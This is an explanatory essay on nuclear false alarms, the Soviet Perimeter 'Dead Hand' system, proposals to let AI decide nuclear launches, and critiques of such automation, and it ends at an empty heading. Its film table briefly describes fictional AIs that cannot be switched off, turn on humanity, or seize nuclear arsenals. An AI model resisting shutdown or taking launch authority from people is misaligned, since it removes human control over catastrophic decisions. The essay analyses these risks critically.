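Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched one Minuteman missile, then four more. The centre's satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had reached the sensors at an unusual angle and resembled rocket exhaust.

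Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, but the missiles would still have been too far away for them to detect. By his own account, Petrov took a few minutes to decide and then told his superiors that the alarm was false. Radar later detected no incoming missiles. Engineers revised the software and began comparing the system's data with data from a satellite in a different orbit.

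By his own account, Petrov reported the alarm but called it false. The political scientist Nathan Orlando, writing in the journal *Survival*, repeats the familiar version, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war. According to RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster, Orlando writes that Petrov was supposed to report the attack, that his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch, and that Petrov did nothing.

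Pavel Podvig has argued that this story overstates Petrov's role. He did not control any missiles, and officers above him would also have assessed the warning. They could have waited for radar confirmation, or for the first explosions. Five warheads could not have destroyed the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, so waiting would have carried little military risk.

Nobody can know what those officers would have done if Petrov had told them the attack was real. Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of a surprise attack that autumn, and a confident report might have pushed them towards a dangerous alert. Orlando's "almost certainly" is still stronger than the evidence supports. Petrov's sound judgment removed one possible route to war, but that route would have ended in a launch only if several other people had also made mistakes.

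### Able Archer, November 1983

During Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed nuclear release procedures, the danger was that Soviet intelligence would observe the exercise accurately but mistake it for preparations for a real attack. No warning computer reported an attack. In a speech the National Security Archive (2018) found in KGB files, the agency's head, Yuri Andropov, made it the KGB's "main objective" not to miss signs of a coming nuclear strike. The KGB also used a computer model to estimate the risk. By 1983 Andropov was leading the Soviet Union and was seriously ill. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* quotes a later US review, which concluded that the rapid turnover of leaders had left authority over Soviet nuclear weapons uncertain.

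Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, noticed that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying, which could have had an innocent explanation. But photographs taken on 9 November, a week into the stand-down, showed fully armed fighters on air-defence alert at a base in East Germany, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. Perroots advised against raising American readiness in response. The exercise ended two days later and the tension eased. American intelligence agencies took much longer to reconsider what they had seen.

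In 1984 the agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". A presidential advisory board disagreed in 1990. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes the board, which thought the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger". History News Network makes the stronger claim that Soviet leaders feared the exercise was a prelude to attack and prepared to strike first.

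Historians who have worked in Eastern European archives are more sceptical. Vojtech Mastny and Simon Miles found little sign that Warsaw Pact leaders treated this exercise as an emergency. Miles argues that the military response was limited and that Soviet intelligence understood NATO's exercises fairly well.

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a war scare. According to the Archive, senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, that NATO might use its autumn exercises as cover for an attack. They could have feared this for months without believing that Able Archer was the attack. Fighters on air-defence alert are consistent with either view, since a worried commander would arm them as a precaution. There is therefore good evidence of dangerous mistrust, but only weak evidence that Soviet leaders were about to launch.

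### The Norwegian rocket of 25 January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. It was larger and flew higher than earlier rockets from the site. To Russian radar operators, its early flight resembled that of a missile launched from an American submarine. A single missile of that kind could start an attack, because a nuclear explosion high above Russia might blind its radars before the main force arrived.

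Norway had announced the rocket launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the Russian radar crews. They passed on a warning that activated President Boris Yeltsin's communications briefcase. Within minutes, the radar track showed that the rocket would land in the sea, well away from Russia. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time.

Norway and Russia tightened their notification procedures. Later in the decade, the United States and Russia agreed to share data on missile launches. In 2000 they signed an agreement to set up a joint centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

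Blair and other critics of rapid launch treated the incident as one of the closest calls of the nuclear age, because the alarm reached a president with only minutes to decide. Podvig and Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, doubt that it came close to war. Relations with the United States were fairly good, only one rocket had been launched, and the briefcase let Yeltsin talk to his commanders but did not launch anything. Yeltsin may also have exaggerated his part in it. The sceptics have the better case on how close Russia came to launching, but the alarm still reached the president because a notice about a scientific experiment was not delivered.

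### Will such systems keep failing?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, used the American alarms to test two theories of dangerous technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that some systems are built in a way that makes accidents "normal". Their parts interact in ways the designers do not foresee, and are so tightly coupled that one failure spreads before people have time to understand it. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control were more optimistic. They found that an organization could run a hazardous operation very reliably with backup equipment, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and staff free to act on their own judgment.

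Sagan thought that Perrow's theory explained the nuclear record better. The alarms of June 1980 support him in several ways. NORAD sent the line-check message to make the system more reliable, but the message became the source of the alarm. The search for the fault then produced another alarm, and a conference meant to end the confusion led to an aircraft taking off.

Sagan also doubted that the organization was learning enough. In March 1980 NORAD's commander assured the Air Force that strict safeguards would prevent a repeat of the November alarm, but within three months a different part of the same system failed. According to the National Security Archive, Sagan criticized officials for blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of the design of the command system. GAO's findings give this some support. The 427M system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions,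 and was five years late. GAO blamed the delays on divided management and on an order to use standard military computers that did not suit NORAD's work.

Hart and Goldwater concluded, more reassuringly, that the electronics had failed but people had correctly judged the result, and that the alarms had brought the country nowhere near nuclear war. Starting the bombers' engines was a sensible precaution that officers could reverse. Peter Huessy, a defender of the land-based missiles, relies on this report in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings*. NORAD also learned something between the alarms. It launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980, and the separate test centre removed the particular cause of the November alarm.

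The senators noticed confusion even after officers had recognized the June data as false, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray signals. In 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". False reports were still occurring, according to GAO's summary of the testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

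Perrow's theory explains why new faults kept appearing, while the optimistic one explains why none of them led to a launch. Sagan's strongest objection is that a false alarm could have coincided with a real launch. Officers dismissed the June alarms largely because the sensors showed no missiles. If the Soviet training launch of March 1980 had taken place during one of those alarms, the sensors would have shown real missiles, one of which had at first seemed able to reach North America. The officers might still have worked out that the alarm was false, but they would have had less time and lost their clearest evidence.

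### What the absence of war can prove

Officers have rejected every known false warning, but this gives only a weak estimate of how often they would fail. Suppose that each threat assessment conference had the same chance, p, of ending in a mistaken launch. The chance that all four would end safely is:

(1 − p)⁴

Even if each incident had a 50 per cent chance of leading to a launch, the chance of four safe endings would be about 6 per cent, so four safe endings cannot rule out a very dangerous system. Using all 147 possible threats gives a tighter limit. If each had a 2 per cent chance of leading to a launch, the chance of no launch would be about 5 per cent, so the true figure was probably lower than 2 per cent. But if each had a one in a thousand chance, the chance of no launch would be 86 per cent, which is easily consistent with the record. At 98 such alerts a year, that rate would still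 produce about one mistaken launch a decade.

The decades since then without a mistaken launch make even that rate less likely. This evidence is not conclusive, because the calculation treats all alerts as alike, and most were weak signals in peacetime. The sample is also biased, because if one of these alarms had led to a full nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study the record. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, make a similar point about Cold War proxy conflicts, attributing the absence of direct war between the great powers to successful, "and sometimes barely successful", management of a continuously high risk.

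### Which errors would a better machine have removed?

A simple error check would probably have stopped the false warnings of June 1980 without more advanced software. In November 1979, a separate test computer would have prevented the alarm, and a program that compared NORAD's display with the raw sensor data could have flagged it within seconds. Such a comparison would not catch false data that entered at the sensor. In another incident from the period, an operator's mistake led a satellite ground station in Australia to transmit test data as real, according to the National Security Archive. The people running the test recognized the error because they knew a test was under way.

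The alarms that began with real objects or natural signals are harder to prevent. Software could have compared the Oregon radar's track with NORAD's catalogue of objects in orbit, but GAO expected false reports of launches to recur because no system could cover every exception. Better sensors and a second viewing angle might have prevented the 1983 satellite alarm, but a program with no examples of that pattern of sunlight could have made the same mistake. In 1995 the radar correctly detected a large rocket rising, and a computer could have matched it to the Norwegian notice if someone had entered the notice.

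More accurate detection would have helped little during Able Archer, because the uncertainty was about what each side intended. The officers' good judgments would also be hard to turn into rules. Petrov doubted the warning because five missiles seemed too few for a real attack. A program could apply the same test, but the Russian officers of 1995 had reason to take even one missile seriously, since it could have been meant to blind them.

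## The Soviet Perimeter system and the case for automatic retaliation

In the 1980s the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system that could order nuclear retaliation after an attack had killed the country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. Western writers usually call it the Dead Hand. Soviet planners feared that accurate new missiles fired from American submarines near the coast could destroy their command posts with only minutes of warning. A leader who expected to die that quickly had a strong reason to fire early, and Perimeter provided another way to make retaliation certain.

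### How Perimeter works

The most detailed account comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped develop the system and later described it to *Wired* magazine. It has six steps:

1. In a crisis, a senior official switches the system on. Until then it is mostly dormant.
2. The system monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
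3. If the sensors register one, the system tests its communication links with the war room of the General Staff.
4. If a link still works and no further signs of attack appear for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down. The working link means that someone is probably alive to give orders.
5. If the links are dead, the system transfers launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, who would not normally have it.
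6. If those officers decide to retaliate, they launch command rockets, which broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they fly over the country.

The tests guard against different mistakes. An earthquake would shake the seismic sensors but would not raise radiation levels, and a cut cable would break contact with Moscow without any sign of an explosion. A single nuclear explosion that also destroyed the General Staff's communications could pass every test, even if it was an accident or a terrorist attack. The duty officers would then be the only remaining safeguard, and they would have little information beyond the sensor readings. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the system, describes three officers in a globe-shaped bunker.

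*Perimeter, Russia's "Dead Hand"*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, cites a Nuclear Threat Initiative document that dates the project's approval to 1974. Engineers flight-tested the command rocket seven times from 1979 to 1986. Six launches succeeded and one partly succeeded. The system entered service in January 1985, before testing ended. The United States also had command rockets, but no equivalent of the sensors and link test that transfer authority to the bunker.

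### Was it ever fully automatic?

Bruce Blair brought the system to public attention in 1993. According to the account he gave *The New York Times*, once someone had switched the system on, an attack on Moscow and a break in communications were enough to launch the rockets, without a decision by officers in the bunker. By 2007 he was calling the retaliation "semi-automatic".

Former Soviet officials had meanwhile given conflicting accounts to BDM, an American defence contractor that interviewed them in the early 1990s.

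| Official | Account |
|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | The system could launch every missile automatically, but only after someone activated it in a crisis |
| Andrian Danilevich, adviser on doctrine to the General Staff | Planners considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous |
| Vitaly Katayev, defence adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee | The system was working by the early 1980s but was not completely automatic |
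| Viktor Surikov, deputy director of a missile research institute | Engineers designed an automatic system, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev rejected it on Korobushin's advice |

Korobushin is the main witness for an automatic system, but Surikov says Korobushin talked the military out of one. The most likely explanation is that engineers designed a fully automatic system that never entered service, and the military instead built Perimeter, which had duty officers. Hoffman gives this account, and Pavel Podvig also says that a launch needs human action. But the accounts are not fully independent, because Yarynich worked with Blair and was one of Hoffman's sources.

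The word "automatic" has added to the confusion because it can describe either the decision to retaliate or the launch of the missiles. Blair said that many Russian missiles could fire on a radio signal without any action by their own crews. Three officers could therefore decide to retaliate, and nobody at the missiles could refuse. American Minuteman crews, by contrast, must still turn their keys to launch.

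Some popular claims about Perimeter have no identifiable source. One is that it can detect whether people in the command posts are still alive. Another is that the command rocket would launch even if no operator had survived. This claim appears in *Putin Has Revived the "Dead Hand" System*, an article on the Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA, which gives no evidence for it, and it contradicts Yarynich.

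Russian officials have said little about Perimeter. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the missile forces, told a newspaper that the system existed and was on combat duty. As Adevărul quotes him, its rockets could carry a retaliatory order to launchers that the command could not otherwise reach. This describes a backup communications link but does not specify who would give the order. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired general who had held a senior post in the missile forces, warned that Perimeter might become ineffective if the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Donald Trump in the summer of 2025. Trump answered on 1 August that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

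In September 2026 the Danish outlet Danwatch, *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center reported that Russia had rebuilt a bunker in the Urals known as Object 1335. Digi24's *Object 1335 under the Mountain of the Apocalypse* summarizes their findings, which draw on more than two million documents. Between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electrical cable for the site. *Russia Has Modernized the Perimeter Nuclear Retaliation System* (Esina, 2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, reports that Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms-control scholar, identified the bunker as the missile forces' command post and the home of Perimeter's control system. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian specialist, linked the work to the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran.

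Russian state media responded inconsistently. Esina reported the modernization without disputing it. Two days later, in the Sputnik Serbia article *Secret Bunker, "Dead Hand" and New Russian Nuclear Weapons*, Ikodinović (2026) called the reports of a restored bunker and a reactivated system untrue. In Belkin (2026), *Expert Kazakov*, the commentator Alexander Kazakov says that Russia has modernized Perimeter but never switched it off. His claim that it runs around the clock conflicts with Yarynich's description of a system that stays dormant until a crisis, unless Kazakov meant only that crews are always on duty. In Tyulyubaeva (2026), *Expert Khodarenok Explains the Purpose of Russia's Perimeter System*, the retired colonel Mikhail Khodarenok says that Perimeter will set off the nuclear forces if an enemy has struck and contact with the leadership is lost. Neither he nor Kazakov is an official.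 The purchases of steel and cable are good evidence of major construction, but they cannot show whether officers still make the final decision.

### Patience and secrecy

Yarynich thought Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. Without it, a leader who receives a doubtful warning must either fire on information that may be wrong or wait and risk that a real attack will leave nobody able to reply. With Perimeter, the leader can switch the system on and wait, because it will retaliate against a real attack even if the leader is dead. If the warning is false, nothing explodes and the system does not launch. Another Russian specialist, Alexander Zheleznyakov, told *Wired* that the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

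This argument is serious because it addresses the main danger of launch on warning by making it less risky to wait. It depends on enough missiles surviving, the command rockets working after a nuclear attack, and a frightened leader trusting that they would. There is no public evidence that any Soviet or Russian leader has ever held back from launching because of Perimeter.

By keeping the system secret, the Soviet government gave up most of its value as a deterrent. An American planner who did not know about Perimeter could still believe that killing the Soviet leaders would prevent retaliation. The same objection to a secret doomsday machine appears in the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*. But secrecy does not undermine Yarynich's argument, because the Soviet leaders were the ones who had to be patient, and they knew about the system. Perimeter therefore makes more sense as reassurance for them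 than as a deterrent.

### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) suggested in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need an automated system of its own. They began by arguing that the time available for a decision was shrinking. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or faster, might arrive six minutes after launch, compared with about 15 for a submarine-launched missile. Stealthy cruise missiles could hit command centres before anyone had detected an attack.

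The article set out four responses. The United States could build forces and communications that could survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed an attack coming. It could place its own fast weapons close to Russia and China, to put them under the same pressure and get them to agree to arms control. Or it could have artificial intelligence detect an attack, choose a response from a list the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces to carry it out. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summed up the proposal as giving AI control of the launch button. This fairly describes the fourth option, though Lowther and McGiffin wrote that their main concern was the shortage of time, whichever remedy the country chose.

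Despite the title, this system would differ from Perimeter, which waits for nuclear explosions and for silence from the leadership, and then relies on human officers. The American system would amount to automated launch on warning, acting on its own assessment of weapons still in flight, possibly while the president was alive and could be reached. The best argument for Perimeter, that it lets leaders wait, does not apply to a system designed to act because there is no time to wait. Lowther and McGiffin quote Hoffman's phrase "ultrafast and automated" to support their account of Perimeter, but do not mention the three officers he describes.

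In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied that the new weapons had changed less than the proposal claimed. Over long distances a hypersonic glider is slower than a ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more time. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can threaten ports, but it can't reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could hit Washington, but that danger dated from the Cold War. This last point is weaker, because an old danger can still be unsolved. A better objection is that automation shortens the time between detecting an attack and responding to it, which doesn't help if no sensor has detected a stealthy missile.

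O'Brien also questioned whether the system could rely on its data. Before a war, an enemy would try to fill American sensors with misleading signals, and once fighting began it would attack the sensors and the networks behind them. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned computers' success at the board game Go, but both players in Go can see every piece. A system cautious enough to ignore strange or missing data might also ignore a real attack, and then it would have no advantage over the people it replaced.

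O'Brien did want AI to help sort intelligence. In 1962 American aircraft and satellites photographed the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* at a nuclear storage base and later in Cuba, but CIA analysts did not put the evidence together until January 1963, after the missile crisis. For the command problem he preferred cheaper remedies, such as mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and sealed instructions for submarine captains to open if the government is destroyed.

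An article in War on the Rocks added that Perimeter follows hard-coded rules, while a machine-learning system might launch for reasons its operators could not understand. A country's other forces also affect how much it gains from automatic retaliation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways. The United States has submarines at sea, so it needs automatic retaliation less than a state that could lose its whole force in one strike. But submarines still need orders, and O'Brien's remedies are ways of making sure they get them.

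### Orlando's defence of human error

Nathan Orlando returned to the question in *Salvific User Error*, published in the April–May 2026 issue of *Survival*. He accepts that a Dead Hand has one real advantage, the certainty that retaliation would go ahead even if part of the command system had failed. But he draws on Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling, two of the founders of nuclear strategy, to argue that nuclear deterrence has depended on time, communication and the chance to think again. In his view, doubt and fear make people slower and less consistent than machines, and this has helped to prevent war.

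According to RTVI, Orlando would let AI analyse intelligence and make systems more reliable, but not decide whether to launch. He points out that such programs handle unfamiliar situations badly, and every nuclear crisis would be unfamiliar. He makes two of his main examples, the moon alarm of 1960 and Petrov's decision in 1983, sound more dramatic than the best evidence supports. His argument does not depend on them, because the better-documented alarms of 1979 and 1980 support it.

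Orlando concludes that governments should discuss a ban on launch decisions by AI, but he thinks nobody could be sure that every state was obeying it. That uncertainty might deter an attacker, who would have to consider that retaliation could be automatic, with no human conscience to delay it. Orlando compares this to the "madman theory", under which a leader gains leverage by seeming irrational enough to carry out a terrible threat. The argument is in tension with his view that AI launch decisions would not make nuclear states more secure. The two views are compatible if suspicion alone is enough to deter, since no state would then have to build the system. But the same suspicion could frighten a rival into attacking first or building an automatic system itself.

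### Do automated threats frighten people more?

Schelling compared a nuclear confrontation to two drivers heading for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash. Handing a launch decision to a computer might work the same way. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain.

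In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. All participants first read a version in which he did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read one in which he threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. In one form of the threat, Putin would keep control of the decision to launch, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence had confirmed that the threat was real and, in the automated form, that the system was on.

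In September 2023, 800 members of the public took part, and about 400 read each form of the threat. An explicit nuclear threat of either kind raised from 35 to 56 per cent the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and reduced support for crossing it from 54 to 45 per cent. A second study, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, used the same milder wording with 117 members of parliament, who each read both forms of the threat in random order.

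| Automated threat compared with one under Putin's control | Public, 2023 | Members of parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Willingness to cross the line | 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Support about 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of a nuclear launch by mistake | More than 13 points higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

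In the second public study, automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to resist was no longer statistically significant. The politicians thought nuclear use about equally likely under both threats, at just under 40 per cent, yet were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that when a computer was involved, the politicians were less sure of their estimates or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation. On the full seven-point scale of support, the effect on the politicians was small, at 0.18 points.

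These results show that a government bent on coercion might be tempted to automate a threat, but they are weaker evidence for an American Dead Hand. The experiments tested a threat made to protect a conquest, and people have good reason to doubt such threats. The threat of nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack is already much more credible, so automating it would add less credibility. The participants also knew for certain that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to prove this to its enemies without showing them how to disable it.

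### When would automation pay?

Let *a* be the chance of a nuclear attack in a given year without automation, *r* the share of those attacks that automation would deter, and *e* the yearly chance of a mistaken launch that it would add. If an attack and a mistaken launch are equally disastrous, automation pays only when:

a × r > e

Suppose that the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 a year and automation would deter a tenth of attacks:

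0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

A system that added a one in 100,000 chance of a mistaken launch would then make the country safer. One that added a one in 1,000 chance would create ten times as much danger as it removed. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of a mistaken launch for other values, all invented for illustration.

| Yearly chance of attack | Automation deters 1% | Automation deters 10% | Automation deters 50% |
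|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The acceptable error rate varies by a factor of 5,000 across the table, and nobody knows which cell is correct. No nuclear-armed state has suffered a nuclear attack, so there is no record from which to calculate *a* or the effect of automation on it. The survey results cannot be used to calculate *r*, because they measure what people in Britain believed about an imaginary threat.

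The error rate is just as hard to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that a system makes fewer than one mistaken launch in 10,000 years, engineers would need to watch it run for about 30,000 years without one. Perimeter has been in service for about 41 years, and may have been dormant for most of them. Simulations could provide many more trials, but only of situations that the designers had thought of.

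Yarynich's argument adds another term, *h*, for the yearly chance of a hasty human launch that the system prevents:

(a × r) + h > e

If a leader had a one in 2,000 chance each year of firing on a false warning, and Perimeter halved that chance, *h* would be one in 4,000. That is more than the benefit from deterrence in the example above, but both figures are guesses. For a secret system *r* is zero, so the case for it depends entirely on *h*. The system that Lowther and McGiffin described would fire on warning, so it could prevent a hasty human launch only if it recognized false alarms better than people do.

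## Films, software critics and missile defence since the 1980s

Western audiences knew the idea of automatic retaliation from films almost thirty years before Blair described Perimeter in public. Film-makers have often returned to nuclear machines since then, but disagree about how people would lose control of them.

| Film | How control fails |
|---|---|
| *Fail-Safe* (1964) | A faulty component sends bombers an order to attack, and the safeguards against fake messages stop anyone from calling them all back |
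| *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) | A general sends bombers without permission, and a secret machine that retaliates automatically turns his attack into the end of the world |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | The United States gives its missiles to a computer that nobody can tamper with, so its makers cannot switch it off |
| *WarGames* (1983) | A computer replaces launch officers who might refuse to fire, and cannot tell a game from a war |
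| *The Terminator* (1984) | A defence network becomes intelligent, decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war |
| *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) | A hostile AI takes over the arsenals of one nuclear state after another |
| *A House of Dynamite* (2025) | No machine takes over, but the sensors cannot show who fired a missile, the interceptors miss, and the president has minutes to respond |

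*WarGames* comes closest to a documented event. In the film, a simulated attack appears on NORAD's screens as if it were real, as test data did in November 1979. No known system resembles the machine in *The Terminator*, but the idea of such a machine has persisted. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that public discussion of AI and nuclear weapons tends to begin with an algorithm that decides by itself to launch, and governments have found that scenario fairly easy to disavow.

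### Reagan's question

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David the weekend it opened in June 1983, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. A few days later, on 8 June by MEL Magazine's account, he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. Kaplan (2016) reports that Vessey returned a week later and told him "the problem is much worse than you think."

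Fifteen months after the question, Reagan signed a directive on computer security, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). He ordered agencies to secure every system that handled classified information in electronic form. He also gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, authority to examine government computers for weaknesses. The released text covers government systems in general and has no special provision for nuclear command.

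An early draft, the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), makes the film's role less certain. An attached note shows that officials were rewriting a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. Their working group first met on 29 August 1983, less than three months after Reagan's question, and the NSA had prepared a draft. The note describes the addition of computers as a significant change, and controversial because it altered the NSA's role. Neither the draft nor the final directive mentions the film. The timing and the addition of computers fit Kaplan's account, but the NSA might have wanted that change anyway.

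Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned in 1967 that a network was only as secure as its least protected part. BRG's *Nervous System* describes how he later assured the writers of *WarGames* that their plot was realistic. The film probably drew the president's attention to a problem that some of his officials already understood. New America and BRG both rely on Kaplan's book for the conversation with Vessey, so their agreement does little to confirm it. There is clearer evidence of the film's influence in Congress, where a House committee report on the computer-crime law of 1984 cited it as a realistic picture of how a home computer could dial into other machines.

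There is less evidence for other claims that films influenced nuclear policy. The Carnegie Endowment advertised an interview with Noah Oppenheim, who wrote *A House of Dynamite*, as a discussion of Hollywood's "surprising influence on nuclear policy", from *Dr. Strangelove* to the submarine film *Crimson Tide*. But Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe two years before *Dr. Strangelove* opened, so the film could not have prompted that order. Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had left him "greatly depressed", but the entry does not show that the film changed a decision.

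Officials use films as shorthand. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former White House arms-control official Pranay Vaddi introduces the subject with *WarGames* and *Terminator 2*. In the same conversation, Chris McGuire, another former official, recalls suggesting in 2021 that the United States promise not to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Despite decades of films about that danger, Pentagon colleagues found the idea weird and saw no need for such a promise.

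### What films do to public opinion

Shortly before *A House of Dynamite* came out, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns to reduce nuclear dangers, commissioned a test of the film's trailer. A thousand Americans watched the trailer and another thousand watched something unrelated. Kimball (2025), in *Film Perspective*, reports that the trailer's viewers were less likely to say that nuclear weapons keep people safe (44.9 per cent) and more likely to want a world without them (75.6 per cent). He doesn't give the other group's figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. He expects the whole film to have a stronger effect, but nobody has tested this. The 2023 film *Oppenheimer* gives some reason for doubt. Among Italians, seeing it did not reduce support for using nuclear weapons, and its one apparent effect, greater support for arms-control talks, did not hold up in every analysis.

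Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about science fiction and autonomous weapons and described the results in Good Authority. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition to them, and asking people about science-fiction films first made no general difference. Only the heaviest viewers of these films were more opposed, especially when asked about the films first, and they may have differed from other people before they saw any of them.

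*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) found a clearer effect in three experiments. Dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical and even violent political action, but did not reduce their trust in politics. None of this research measured what people want machines to do in nuclear command.

### Computer scientists against launch on warning

While *WarGames* was in cinemas, some computer scientists were making a more technical case against trusting such machines. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility began in 1981 as an electronic mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, and became a formal organization in 1983. Its members thought people who knew how programs fail had a duty to tell the public.

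Brian Cantwell Smith, one of the founders, used the moon alarm of 1960 to explain why even a flawless program can go wrong. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification fits the world. The designers of the Thule radar, for example, had not accounted for the moon.

In 1984 Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, over launch on warning. Johnson claimed that the policy left so little time that computers would in effect make a decision the Constitution gives to Congress and the president. Federal courts dismissed the case as a political question, without examining how well the warning system worked. Johnson's claim went too far, because officers and the president would still have to act, and officers had rejected the false warnings of 1979 and 1980. But he was right that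 a president with seven minutes could do little to check the computers' warnings.

### Parnas's case against the software

In March 1983 Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed "Star Wars", to develop weapons that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Its computers would have to track many thousands of missiles, warheads and decoys and decide which weapon should fire at which target.

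David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on programs for Navy aircraft, joined the panel advising on this task and resigned on 28 June 1985. He told The New York Times (1985) that he did not oppose weapons development in general, but that scientists had "no technological magic" to do what the president wanted. Parnas's *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* contains the eight short essays he submitted with his resignation.

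He began with the difference between software and most other engineering. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and then twenty, it will almost certainly hold fifteen, because a small change in the load causes a small change in the result. In a program, one different digit can lead to a completely different sequence of instructions, so success in two tests says little about the cases between them. There are also far too many cases to test. A program that depends on 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has:

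2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations

Testing a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years. Programmers therefore find and correct many serious faults only once people are using a program under real conditions.

Parnas argued that SDI's programmers would never get this chance. They could not know exactly how Soviet missiles and decoys would behave, and Soviet engineers would try to make them behave unexpectedly. During an attack, parts of the computer network would be under fire. No rehearsal could reproduce thousands of missiles and nuclear explosions in space, so the first realistic test would be a war. The battle would be over in 30 to 90 minutes, too soon to find and repair a fault.

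Parnas did not think artificial intelligence would solve the problem. Programmers built the expert systems of the time by watching specialists and adjusting the rules until the program handled the available examples. He thought this made a program's behaviour in a new situation even harder to predict. Mathematical proof would not help either, because it needs an exact specification, and nobody could write one for an attack whose details were unknown.

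### Would loose coupling tolerate errors?

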